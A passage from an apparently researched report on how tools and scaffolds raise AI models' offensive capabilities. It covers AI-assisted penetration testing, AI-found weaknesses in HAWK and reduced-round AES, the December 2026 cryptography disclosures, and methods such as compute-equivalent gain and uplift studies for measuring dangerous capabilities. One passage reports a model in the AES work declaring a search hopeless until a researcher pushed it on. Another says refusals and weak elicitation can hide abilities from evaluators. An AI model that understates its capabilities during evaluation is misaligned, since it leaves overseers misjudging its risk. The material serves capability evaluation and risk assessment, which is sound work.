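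CheckMate combines Claude Code, security tools and classical planners, all of which were already available, and it did better than Claude Code with the standard tools. The point about public techniques therefore has the same weakness as the argument that ChemCrow adds little because its tools are already available separately.

For misuse, the lower cost is probably the least important part of that gain. Most attackers willing to spend $0.68 on a target would also spend $1.45, although the saving adds up over thousands of targets. Greater reliability with less supervision could matter more, because it reduces the skill an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, because their study had no human participants to compare with and without the system.

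Keeping CheckMate's code private would also have limited effect while comparable systems are public. One of these, PentestGPT v2 by Deng and colleagues, compromised four of the five networked machines for about $28.50 in model fees. Defenders can use it for the same price, which is far less than a human penetration test costs, though a human tester may also explain how to fix what they find.

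## Cryptographic weaknesses found with AI in 2026

Penetration-testing agents such as CheckMate exploit mistakes in particular programs, which the programs' makers can correct once they know about them. A flaw in the mathematics of cryptography is much harder to repair because it affects every program that uses the method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two mathematical results of this kind, published in July. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had led to more serious findings, and the US government told operators of sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster.

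### Why security depends on hard problems

Cryptography keeps information secret and lets a computer check who sent it. Much of it relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. Multiplying the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633 takes one step, but someone who knows only 8,633 and tries the primes in order needs 24 attempts to find a factor. RSA, a widely used encryption method, typically relies on numbers of more than 600 digits, which no known program on an ordinary computer can factor in a useful amount of time.

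Public-key encryption lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Nobody has proved that there is no fast way to break it, so Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind it "shaky". Symmetric ciphers, where both sides hold the same secret key, scramble the data many times over. People trust them mainly because experts have tried for decades to break them and failed.

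Better mathematics can therefore help attackers break a cryptographic method that banks and governments already use, or help defenders expose a weak one before anybody adopts it. SIKE, a candidate for a US standard, reached the fourth round of the selection process before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

Connecting a solver to a language model does little by itself to help break a cipher. A cipher's specification is already exact, so the model has hardly anything to formalise. The designers also choose keys large enough that no known procedure will finish in a practical amount of time, so an attacker needs a new idea that shortens the search.

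### HAWK

A digital signature shows that a message or website is authentic. HAWK is a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's schemes if they become powerful enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards for cryptography, accepted HAWK into the third round of a competition after two years of expert review.

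Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not available to the general public, to find a faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys. Cryptographers measure such an improvement by the number of operations that the best known attack needs. They write it as a power of two, so lowering the exponent by one halves the work. Anthropic gives the figures for the smallest size of HAWK, and *Beyond LWE* (2026), a study of the assumptions behind quantum-resistant cryptography, gives them for the two larger ones:

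| Size | Operations before | Operations after | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> | about 8 × 10<sup>31</sup> times |

The attack recovered a HAWK-256 key in hours on a single server, but that size exists for testing. Attacking HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, is still impractical because it would take 2<sup>108</sup> operations, or about ten trillion years at a trillion operations a second.

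Anthropic describes the attack as "effectively cutting its key strength in half". This slightly overstates the effect, since the exponents in the table fall by between 28% and 41%. Halving better describes the change in the size of the underlying mathematical problem, which is how *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) states the result.

HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of the keys, but small keys were much of its appeal. They withdrew it on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). The security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that the withdrawal came about 17 hours after the announcement and that another cryptographer had confirmed the result within about five hours. Anthropic had already sent the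 attack to the designers in June.

The attack put no production system at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK. It also doesn't apply to the other candidates in the competition or to Falcon, a related scheme.

### A weaker version of AES

The second result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 and is now the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 repeats the same scrambling step for ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin, and the new attack works on a seven-round version. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its type, depending on how one measures running time.

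Even with this speed-up, the attack is far from practical. It requires the attacker to choose 2<sup>105</sup> messages and have the victim encrypt them all with the same key. Encrypting them at a trillion messages a second would take more than a trillion years, and the speed-up only shortens the calculation that follows. The full ten-round cipher is unaffected.

Anthropic also reported early results on other ciphers. The best was an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. It again applies to a shortened version, with 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds, and recovers keys within hours on a desktop computer. The previous best attack needed about 2<sup>86</sup> operations.

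### How much people helped

Each of the two main results cost about $100,000 in model fees. For HAWK, one Anthropic researcher worked with a group of Mythos agents for about 60 hours in total. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use. One agent rejected the decisive idea too early, but another worked out how to use it.

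For AES, another researcher built a scaffold in which the model could propose hypotheses and test them by experiment. The first runs produced nothing, and the model's messages stated that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rewrote the scaffold to search for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages. None contained mathematics, and each told the model to keep looking for something difficult and worth publishing. One also stopped it from switching to a different cipher.

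The model did most of the technical work, but a person kept it going. As with the Zebra puzzles, the result depended on elicitation, in this case some encouragement and a better scaffold. Both changed together, so it's unclear which helped more.

### What the tools contributed

For the HAWK work, the agents had Python, the computer algebra system Sage and a library of published papers. They combined a long literature review with mathematical reasoning and computational experiments, then wrote a program that carried out the whole attack. The AES scaffold also let the model run experiments. Anthropic mentions no constraint solver or proof checker in its account of either case.

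Anthropic published the model's written reasoning from the session that produced the main AES idea. The model reviewed what earlier agents had found, proposed and rejected several ideas, arrived at the one that worked, and tested it mathematically and by computation. This suggests that the idea came from reasoning in text and that code was more useful for testing it. But the earlier agents had also been running experiments, and their results could have led the model to the idea.

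Python and Sage had been available for years, and HAWK's human reviewers could have used both. Only the model was new, so the tools alone are unlikely to explain the discovery. The model may still have needed them, since Anthropic reports no run in which it worked without them.

To separate the model's contribution from that of the tools, researchers would have to run the same model on the same problem several times with the same budget, changing only the tools. The model might first have only text and published papers, then Python as well, then Sage, and finally a constraint solver or proof checker. The researchers should record separately whether the model found the main idea and whether it produced a working attack, since code may matter little for the idea but a great deal for the attack. They would also need a problem whose solution the model could not have seen in training. At $100,000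 a run, five runs under each of the four conditions would cost $2 million.

This could be tried more cheaply on *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a test set that Anthropic helped to build with academic cryptographers. It contains 191 cryptographic designs, most of them from past NIST competitions. The designs are real, unlike the combination-lock puzzle that SymBench calls "Cryptanalysis", and nobody inserted their weaknesses on purpose. For each design, a model reads the source code and has to submit a program that breaks it.

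The set includes 49 designs that experts had already broken in practice. Of the five models tested, the weakest broke 32 of these and the strongest, Mythos 5, broke 42. The models probably remembered some of the published attacks, although when the researchers read the successful attempts, they found that the models had often used a different method from the known one. Each model also broke 6 to 12 designs for which the researchers knew of no practical attack. In one case, two models independently found the same way to recover the full secret key.

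When a model failed on one of the 49 broken designs, it had typically identified the right type of weakness but used up its budget before turning it into a working attack program. Better tools might help most at this stage. Fluri and colleagues don't report a comparison of models with and without tools, but their set of designs would be suitable for one. A model without code execution could still write an attack program, but couldn't run and correct it before submitting it.

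### Checking an attack

Anyone with the right hardware can check a complete attack by generating a fresh secret key, running the program and seeing whether it recovers the key. They don't need to understand the mathematics or trust whoever wrote the program. The attacks on the smallest size of HAWK and on shortened LEA both passed this kind of test.

Nobody can carry out the AES attack, so it cannot be tested by running it. The claim that it is hundreds of times faster depends on a written analysis, and a mistake there could remove some or all of the gain. The model found the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and preparing the paper.

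CryptanalysisBench relies on the same distinction. Its software reruns each submitted program with new random keys and counts a design as broken only if the program still succeeds, so no person or language model has to judge the answer. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work for theoretical attacks that are too slow to run. A successful run also doesn't show that the model found an interesting weakness. The researchers used a language model to help create smaller, easier versions of many of the stronger designs, and the tested models exploited accidental flaws in some of these versions.

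A proof checker could help with attacks like the one on AES by verifying each step of the analysis. An expert would still have to check the formalisation, because a small error in its count of the attack's computational work could account for the whole speed-up.

This difference favours attackers, because only attacks that can be run in practice do damage. Defenders also have to examine theoretical results, because a small improvement on paper may be an early warning of a practical attack.

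### The December warnings

On 30 November, Anthropic published AI-assisted research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new quantum-resistant standards. A few days later, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who shared the 2012 Turing Award, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the proposed attack needs a quantum computer and that a threat to current systems would take resources "of astronomical proportions".

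The government's warning was about different, unpublished findings. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for code-breaking and protecting classified networks, issued a statement with two other government offices. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Eight technology companies supported the call.

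In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. NIST's new standards were not affected because they rest on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

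Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods or published the size of the effect. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects inferences and second-hand reports from several well-informed people, some of whom suspect elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much of the web. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. This is useful evidence from outside the two companies, but the public can't check the discovery in the way that cryptographers checked the HAWK attack. Nobody has said whether algebra software, solvers or proof checkers played a part, so the December findings don't yet show what tools contribute.

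According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the secrecy itself led to rumours that the most common forms of encryption had been broken, and the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

### A faster move to new encryption

The US government had already planned to replace older encryption because of quantum computers. A presidential order in June told federal agencies to move their high-value systems to new encryption by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. NIST has said it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

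The hurry is understandable because, as Fluri and colleagues point out, a single break affects every system built on the same method, some of these systems take years to change, and a break can expose past communications. Someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago could read them once an attack becomes practical. But Soghoian worries that a rushed replacement will cost much more than a planned one and may take important systems offline. Operators also can't easily decide what to replace first if nobody tells them which methods are weak.

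The new quantum-resistant standards have had less scrutiny than the old ones, and Anthropic's November research shows that AI systems are already finding theoretical attacks on the mathematics behind them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, sensibly concludes that readiness depends more on being able to replace an algorithm quickly than on trusting any particular one.

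### Should the research slow down?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted that neither side had yet confirmed this. Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and added that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA then disputed these reports, saying it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement announced no pause.

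One argument for restriction is that someone could steal the work. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials fear China could use stolen findings to make progress on breaking encryption. He also reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, even an unfinished attack would be valuable to a thief, and the safest way to prevent its theft is not to develop it. The argument is stronger because replacing encryption is slow, whereas software companies can often fix an ordinary bug in days.

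Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research. People trust cryptographic methods because many independent experts have publicly tried to break them, and she doesn't believe that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause would leave the weakness in place while others looked for it. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quote her argument in their statement, also have a commercial interest. These interests are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

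Nobody in this debate proposes to publish the unpublished attacks now. The disagreement is about whether other groups would find the same weaknesses before the affected systems can be replaced. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could do so too, although the joint statement doesn't say whether the companies found the same ones. But the best models that anyone can download are still some months behind the leading American ones. A pause might therefore delay a rival that depends on stolen results, but it would do little to slow one that can build its own models and is already looking for weaknesses.

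There is a stronger case for continuing the research if it produces fixes as well as attacks. In a sense it did with HAWK, because the designers withdrew a weak scheme before anyone relied on it. Research on methods already in use calls for more caution, because each new finding adds to the damage a thief could do until the replacement is finished.

Safeguards on commercial models cover only part of the risk. GLM-5.2, which broke 32 of the 49 known-weak designs in CryptanalysisBench, is an open-weight model, and Python and Sage are free. Access to the strongest models is about the only thing used in the HAWK attack that a company can still withhold.

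## Measuring what a tool adds: compute-equivalent gain and controlled comparison

The attack on HAWK did not show how much the model contributed and how much came from Python and Sage, and CheckMate's tests did not separate the contributions of its planner and its library. One way to measure a tool's contribution is to estimate how much more training a model would need to do equally well without it. This estimate is a rough guide when a tool makes a model better at tasks it can already do, but it doesn't work when the tool makes a new task possible, as solvers often do. For questions about misuse, a controlled experiment with people is more informative, though it costs far more.

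### Converting a tool into training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it as a common unit for comparing tools, prompts, scaffolds and other improvements that developers add after the main training. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge test may be very different achievements. More training usually raises both scores, so researchers can ask how much extra training each improvement is worth:

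1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score *p* without the tool.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute when it has the tool.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute that a model without the tool would need to score *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The definition assumes efficient training, so that *C* and *C′* are the smallest amounts of compute that reach those scores.

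Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. These results rarely include enough models to find *C′* exactly, so the researchers often looked for cases where a smaller model with a tool beat a larger model without one. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

For Toolformer, the larger model was OpenAI's GPT-3. The model underneath Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Toolformer scored higher on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so on those tests its gain was at least

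(3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>) / (1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>) ≈ 20.7,

which the paper gives as "above 20". On another set of questions, a comparison with Meta's OPT model gave a gain above 7. On translation the gain was 1, meaning no improvement, even though Toolformer had a translation system to call. A figure for a tool therefore means little without the name of the task.

Teaching the model to use these tools took about 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, or roughly 0.1% of its original training. The measure interests people who work on AI policy mainly because few organisations can afford twenty times the training compute, but many can afford an extra 0.1%. The equivalence is narrow, however, because Toolformer matched a much larger model on tasks that suited its tools, whereas twenty times more training would have improved the model at nearly everything.

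Where a direct comparison wasn't possible, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed a log-linear relationship, in which multiplying the compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. One of their examples is a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems. A better way of training the verifier raised accuracy by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one, so the 8 points were worth

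200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8

times the compute. A verifier is not a solver, but the same calculation would work for a solver if the scores were available.

### Newer estimates

The 2023 figures describe models many generations old, but they still circulate. A summary on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, gives the typical gain as 5 to 30. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), cites research that found gains of 5 to 20.

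Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the method to models trained to reason at length. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier models, which is more realistic than a straight line because scores can't exceed 100%. The central estimate is a gain of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. It depends on guesses about which older model each reasoning model was built from. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from extra computation when they are used. The estimate is for reasoning, so it can't replace the old figures for tools.

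*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) redefines the gain as a function of scale, *f*(*C*), instead of one fixed number. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*). According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the paper found that the gain from switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 28 times at 10<sup>17</sup>.

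It is hard to predict whether a solver will add more or less to a larger model. Larger models are better at formalisation, which should increase the gain. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. But larger models also need the solver less, and the newer models scored almost 100% on standard logic tests without one. A gain measured on one model may therefore be too high or too low for its successor.

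### Where the ratio loses its meaning

Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families. They differ in design and training data as well as size, so the tools may not account for the whole factor of 20. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for two of their 13 estimates, including the one for Toolformer. They also warn that researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks that suit their method, and to report comparisons with larger models when these make the method look good.

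Extrapolation causes even bigger errors. Minerva was a Google model with extra training on scientific papers. It answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. The log-linear calculation gives these two techniques a combined gain of 6 on school mathematics and 1,200,000 on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates "implausibly high". Epoch AI also points out that a very large gain can imply a training run that would need more data than exists.

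The formula shows where such numbers come from. If every tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10<sup>(p\* − p)/b</sup>.

Suppose a tool adds 30 points. The compute-equivalent gain is 100 if *b* is 15, a million if *b* is 5, and 10<sup>30</sup> if *b* is 1. The tool is equally useful in all three cases, and only the benefit of further training differs. As *b* approaches zero, the compute-equivalent gain grows without limit.

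Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated when a model without the tool can't do the task at any size. GPT-4o's Sudoku score, which rose from 0 to 100% with code, is close to such a case. If larger models of the same kind also score zero without code, the formula has no value for *C′*. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues left out figures for many agent systems and suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

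This limitation is minor for most enhancements, but for solvers it affects the results that matter most for misuse, the long searches and deductions that a model working in text almost never completes. The ratio is most reliable for a tool like a calculator that corrects occasional mistakes, and least reliable for a solver that makes an infeasible task feasible. The ratio is also undefined for any solver that raises success from 0, whether to 2% or to 100%.

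Assessors can avoid the problem by directly reporting success rates with and without the solver, for a stated amount of time and money. This gives up the common unit but keeps the information needed to judge a risk.

### A controlled comparison with people

Uplift depends on what a person could do by other means, so comparing a model's success rates with and without a solver doesn't measure it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend testing people with conventional resources such as a search engine, the model alone, and people with the model. They also recommend varying the tools and scaffolds, because uplift can depend heavily on them.

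To measure a solver's part in the uplift, a study needs to separate it from the model's. It could compare these four conditions:

- the model alone
- a person with the solver
- a person with the model
- a person with both

Researchers also need a baseline group with only conventional resources to calculate the separate gains. They should assign people to groups at random and give every group the same time and budget, including model fees and computing costs. Otherwise the group with both tools might do better only because it could make more attempts, a possibility that CodeSteer's experiments couldn't rule out.

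The following example uses invented numbers. Each is the percentage of attempts that succeed within eight hours and a $100 budget, either on a harmless task or on a safe substitute for a hazardous one.

| Condition | Harmless task | Substitute for hazardous task |
|---|---|---|
| Person with conventional resources | 5 | 2 |
| Model alone | 15 | 3 |
| Person with solver | 10 | 4 |
| Person with model | 20 | 6 |
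| Person with both | 55 | 12 |

On the harmless task, the solver by itself adds 5 points to the baseline and the model by itself adds 15. If the two gains simply added up, people with both would succeed 25% of the time. They actually succeed 55% of the time, so the joint effect is 30 points. In general,

joint effect = both − solver only − model only + baseline,

which here is 55 − 10 − 20 + 5 = 30. A result like this would make sense if most people couldn't write valid solver input and the model did it for them. On the substitute for the hazardous task, the joint effect is only 12 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 4 points.

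For people who already have the model, the solver adds 35 points on the harmless task and 6 on the other, so an assessor who tested only puzzles would expect far too large an effect. But those 6 points double the number of people who succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as a ratio,

U = success with AI / success without AI,

and suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a ratio of 5. In the right-hand column, the ratio is 3 for the model and 6 for the model with the solver. A study that left out the solver would have found a result below that level. Whether 12% is alarming also depends on how much harm one success could do, which no ratio can express.

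The model-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answer. A condition with the model and solver but no person would also be worth adding, and it requires no participants. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better alone than when novices used them, and the same could happen with solvers.

Like the compute-equivalent gain, the uplift ratio fails when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. An infinite ratio is a sensible reason to investigate, but zero successes in a small group doesn't show that success is impossible. If none of 20 people succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reporting the number of successes and the size of each group lets readers see this uncertainty.

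Sampling error is an even greater problem for the joint effect, because its estimate combines the errors of four groups. With 50 people in each group, the 95% margin in the invented example is about 20 points either way on the harmless task, so the 30-point effect is probably real. On the other task, the estimate is 4 points with a margin of about 13. Reducing that margin to 4 points would take roughly 530 people per group, or more than 2,100 in total. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety.

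### Choosing a safe substitute

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills. In GPT-4's red-team test, for example, the proxy was a search for an alternative to a leukaemia drug. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks along many dimensions and checking whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on other tasks that resemble it. They suggest, as a possible minimum, that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results. That could still leave nearly three quarters unexplained, so meeting this minimum is a weak basis for declaring a system safe.

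The experiments with puzzles, logic problems and security agents suggest which features a proxy for testing solvers should share with the hazardous task. The most important is probably how much of the problem is stated explicitly. Sudoku would be a poor proxy for a task in which most of the work is deciding what to tell the solver. The length of the search, the consequences of a failed attempt and whether the person can check the answer without outside help also matter. If the hazardous task includes laboratory work, the proxy may cover only one step, and a large gain on that step might hardly change the chance of completing the whole task.

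A harmless proxy task reveals little about whether a model would refuse a harmful one. Assessors should therefore check separately whether safeguards still work when a task reaches a solver in abstract form.

### Lower bounds and safety buffers

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best tools and other enhancements available, since other people can add them after release. They argue that even this result is only a lower bound, because someone may later find a better tool or a better way to use an existing one. *The Elicitation Game*, which tests methods for drawing out hidden abilities, notes that people have already found unsuspected capabilities in models, sometimes long after release.

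Their remedy is a safety buffer, a margin that triggers protective measures before a model reaches the level judged dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and counted a threshold as reached once the model passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore trigger precautions while still failing most of its attempts.

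It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to allow for later enhancements without giving the size of the allowance. There is some evidence to base a figure on, but it is conflicting.

METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much further effort can add by testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and computer administration. OpenAI's training after the initial stage raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained another model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This added 8 points, which could have been chance. The result suggests that a modest buffer may be enough for a model whose developer has already trained it well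 as an agent. However, even the simplest version could run Python, so the result isn't evidence about adding exact computation to a model that lacks it.

More recent results from METR also suggest caution about assuming large gains. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's simpler general-purpose ones. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of statistical resamplings of the data, which is practically a tie, and Codex did better with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. The commercial scaffolds were designed for working with a user, but METR's tests had no user, and GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help when no one was there to respond.

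By contrast, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a very large gain from scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. The best results came when stronger models built the scaffold, so a scaffold can give a cheap model some of an expensive model's ability. The study compares runs with and without each technique, but many techniques appeared together, so it can't determine which caused the improvement.

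These results make it hard to defend using one buffer for all tasks. A buffer based on METR's mixed collection would probably be too small for a task with explicit rules and a long search, and one based on Sudoku would be far too large for most other tasks.

### Forecasting later gains

A buffer is a forecast of what future tools will add. The forecast matters most when a company releases a model's weights or somebody steals them, because the company can't withdraw the model if a better tool appears. In a write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, Eli and Joel extended the work of Davidson and colleagues to estimate how quickly such gains grow. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on how well enhancements combine, and testing enhancements directly on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on average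 gains across ordinary tasks.

A particular gap is the effect of combining enhancements. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns, so two enhancements with gains of 5 and 10 would together give a gain of less than 50. By contrast, the solver and the model in the invented example above help more together than apart. Both patterns are possible, because two ways of correcting the same mistake will overlap, whereas a model that can write formal input and a solver that can use it each supply something the other lacks.

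Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to forecast uplift. Researchers would use past studies to relate uplift to models' scores on public benchmarks, estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run experiments with people only in doubtful cases. This could work for small updates but would be less reliable after a new kind of tool arrives, because the past studies would contain no examples of it.

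### How testers draw out capabilities now

The UK institute's protocol counts access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet as part of elicitation, along with better prompts and scaffolds. Its checklist includes choosing a proper baseline, running a pilot, fixing obvious failures and recording negative results. The institute also considers what different attackers could manage, since only some have the skill or money for complex scaffolds. For solvers, this would mean reporting separate results for a novice with an ordinary assistant and an expert who can write formal input.

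*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from NAAIMES, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed guidance on avoiding false gains. It recommends dividing the test questions into a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. Testers shouldn't look at the last group while they are still making changes. If He and Wang had chosen their worked example for the Zebra puzzles by trying it on the final questions, its 36-point benefit would have been inflated. Testers should also record every change they make, the number of attempts, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

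This guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives preliminary, voluntary advice on testing both models and agent systems, and was open for comment until the end of March 2026. The network's document leaves scaffold design and studies of human uplift to other publications, although these are the topics most relevant to a solver's effect on misuse.

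UK AISI also found in its security tests that each doubling of the number of tokens a system was allowed to use added about the same number of percentage points to its success rate. The researchers could not precisely separate the contributions of the model and the scaffold. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that testing at a single fixed budget can understate what agents are able to do.

According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a larger token budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and made no difference on a set of medical tasks. Solvers and proof checkers provide this kind of feedback, so their benefit may grow with the budget, and a comparison at one small budget could miss most of it. A careful study would repeat the comparison at several budgets.

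### What outside evaluators can reach

Outside evaluators can connect a solver to a model with only "black-box" access, which lets them send requests and read the answers, but this may not be enough to find the most the system can do. Toolformer and CodeSteer both depended on extra training, and training the model itself requires deeper access. In 2024, METR could adjust GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited training service, and it thought full access might have produced stronger results. Evaluators may also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since a refusal can hide an ability.

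In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access. At the highest, evaluators can inspect the model's internal workings, train it further and see comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. They argue that better access reduces missed dangers and false alarms, but it also increases the risk of leaks and takes up the company's staff time. They think safeguards from other industries could deal with much of this.

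Time is another limit. Two outside evaluators, one of them the UK institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That may be enough to run an existing test but leaves little time to build and debug a scaffold around a new solver. Evaluators' freedom to publish also varies. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report.

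### Cost, exaggeration and the number of tools

The most practical objection to this testing is its cost. The UK institute concedes that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), and studies with hundreds of participants can take months while companies release new models. A reasonable compromise is to begin by testing the model without human users, with and without the solver, on a few proxy tasks. A large study of people is hard to justify if the solver makes little difference even with a generous budget, but easier to justify if the solver turns frequent failure into frequent success. This shortcut could miss cases where a person supplies what the model lacks, so assessors should still run some small trials with people.

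Critics can also object that testing with the best tools overstates the risk, because few attackers have a team of specialists, an unlimited budget and a model without safeguards. Evaluators can answer much of this objection by reporting separate results for different kinds of attacker. METR (2024) also tried to avoid making its example protocol for other evaluators "overly conservative".

Chance can also exaggerate results. Suppose testers try 20 combinations of tools, with 20 attempts each, and every combination has a true success rate of 10%. The chance that at least one will score 25% or higher is 59%. Testers who report only the best score will overstate the system's ability, unless they retest the winning combination on new questions.

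Assessors also cannot test every combination of tools. Ten tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the case with none, and each combination allows many prompts and scaffolds. But many tools do similar work, and testing one good constraint solver will usually reveal more than testing five. Assessors can start from the hazardous task, identify the step that limits the model, and choose tools that might remove that limit. They will still miss some combinations, which is a reason to keep a buffer and to test again when an important new tool appears. Davidson and colleagues add that a company could keep a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers used its model and could restrict dangerous enhancements.

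## What current rules require when a tool is added to a model

Suppose a company with ten employees pays for access to a leading model and connects it to a symbolic planner, much as CheckMate does. The company sells the system to businesses that want to test the security of their own networks, but a criminal could also use it to break into a network. The company hasn't trained or altered the model, yet the combined system finds a complete route into a test network in 60% of attempts, compared with 10% for the model alone (both figures are invented).

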